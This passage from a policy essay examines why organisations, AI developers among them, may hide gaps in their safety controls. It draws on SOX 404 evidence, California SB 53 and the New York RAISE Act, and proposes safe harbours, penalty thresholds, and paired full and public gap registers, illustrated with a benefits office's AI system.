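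That omission matters for the incentive to disclose. Suppose a company that restates has a 10% chance of a penalty if it had kept quiet about a control weakness and a 16% chance if it had disclosed it. Disclosure still lowers the overall risk of a penalty if it cuts the chance of a restatement by more than 37.5%, since 0.16 × 0.625 = 0.10. But a manager who repairs the weakness without telling anyone gets both the lower chance of a restatement and the lower chance of a penalty if one occurs. A quiet repair is therefore best for the company, even though investors rely on faulty controls until it is finished.

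The same reasoning could ruin a gap register. The head of software at the benefits office might leave a gap out until it is repaired, or avoid testing a control so that there is nothing to list. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) found that only a minority of companies that restated their accounts had admitted their existing weaknesses, and that the share fell over time. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to admit them. An AI developer raising money for data centres has a similar reason to leave gaps out of its register.

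### Making candour cheaper than silence

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people from a penalty if they meet set conditions. For a gap register, the law could bar a regulator from using an entry to increase a fine if the organisation listed the gap before anyone was harmed, kept its compensating control working and met the original date. The protection should end when the date passes, and it should never stop an applicant who lost an appeal from seeking compensation. Otherwise the organisation could gain immunity by recording a problem without fixing it.

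The good-faith exception in SB 53 is much narrower, because it protects honest mistakes in public statements but not honest reports of missing controls. The legislature added it in amendments that also weakened the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, those amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of models used inside the company confidential.

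Mandatory reporting would stop the register from being a burden that only candid organisations bear. But Section 404 was already mandatory, and about 80% of the companies in the study had not reported a weakness before they restated. A duty to report works only if hiding a gap is likely to cost more than listing it. If listing a gap costs an organisation *c*, outsiders find an unlisted gap with probability *p*, and the penalty for hiding it is *F*, listing is cheaper when

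*pF* > *c*.

If listing a gap costs $20,000 and a hidden gap has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $200,000 to make listing cheaper. If independent searches raise that chance to 50%, a penalty above $40,000 is enough. New York defines a large AI developer as one with annual revenue of more than $500 million. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue, too little to make such a developer list a gap that could delay an important product. More frequent outside tests, or a rule that stops the affected work when a tester finds a hidden gap, would probably do more.

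Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce the danger from attackers and the risk of embarrassment, but not necessarily the legal danger. Under the RAISE Act, large developers must regularly send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office must restrict access to the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. But it may pass them to other government bodies and must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer, so a company's lawyers will write such a report knowing that the attorney general may read it.

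### A full register and a public one

An organisation can limit these dangers by keeping one register and publishing part of it. Staff who repair or test controls see every field of the entries they work on, and auditors see the whole register. The public version gives at least the kind of control, severity, age and target date for each gap, with a count of anything withheld. Both versions use the same identifiers, so an auditor can match them line by line.

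The two gaps below show how this could work at the benefits office on 1 March. Staff found G-1 on 12 January. Suppose they found G-2, the incomplete filter for personal data, on 2 February. The severity labels are the groups from the office's decision tree.

| Public field | G-1 | G-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of control | Human review of letters | Filtering of personal data |
| Severity | Middle group | Top group |
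| Age | 48 days | 27 days |
| Target date | 31 March | 30 April |
| Extra description | The send button works on unopened drafts | The filter does not yet cover everything applicants send |
| Advice to applicants | Phone to confirm any appeal deadline | Ask for a caseworker to handle your case without AI |
| Withheld | Nothing | The exact scope, the evidence and the details of the closure test |

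The office publishes more than the minimum about G-1 because the information helps applicants but not attackers. For G-2, a precise list of what the filter misses might help someone misuse the system and would add little to the advice. An auditor, however, needs that list to judge the size of the gap.

Below the table, the office would state that the register has six entries, and that it has withheld none completely but has withheld details of one for security reasons. It could promise to publish those details when G-2 closes, or by 29 June at the latest, 60 days after the target date. As under Transluce's policy, the deadline could move if the office is making a good-faith effort, but an auditor should have to agree.

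Even a short public entry can reveal too much if it points to a single system. An attacker who reads "Network access, top group, open until 30 April" learns where to look and how long they have. In that case, the organisation should withhold the entry and include it only in the count of withheld gaps. The count should give the age of the oldest one, so that a councillor who reads "three withheld, the oldest for 412 days" can see that something is wrong without learning where. The IRS's inspector general did something similar when it withheld what the late repairs were but published how many there were.

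An organisation could hide awkward gaps by classing them all as sensitive. OMB's rule for AI inventories is a good start because it forbids agencies from withholding an entry to avoid embarrassment, but only someone who sees the full register can enforce such a rule. An auditor should check every entry withheld in full and a random sample of those partly withheld, and publish how many were withheld without a good security reason. If the office has to restore those entries under their original dates, it cannot make a gap look newer by hiding it.
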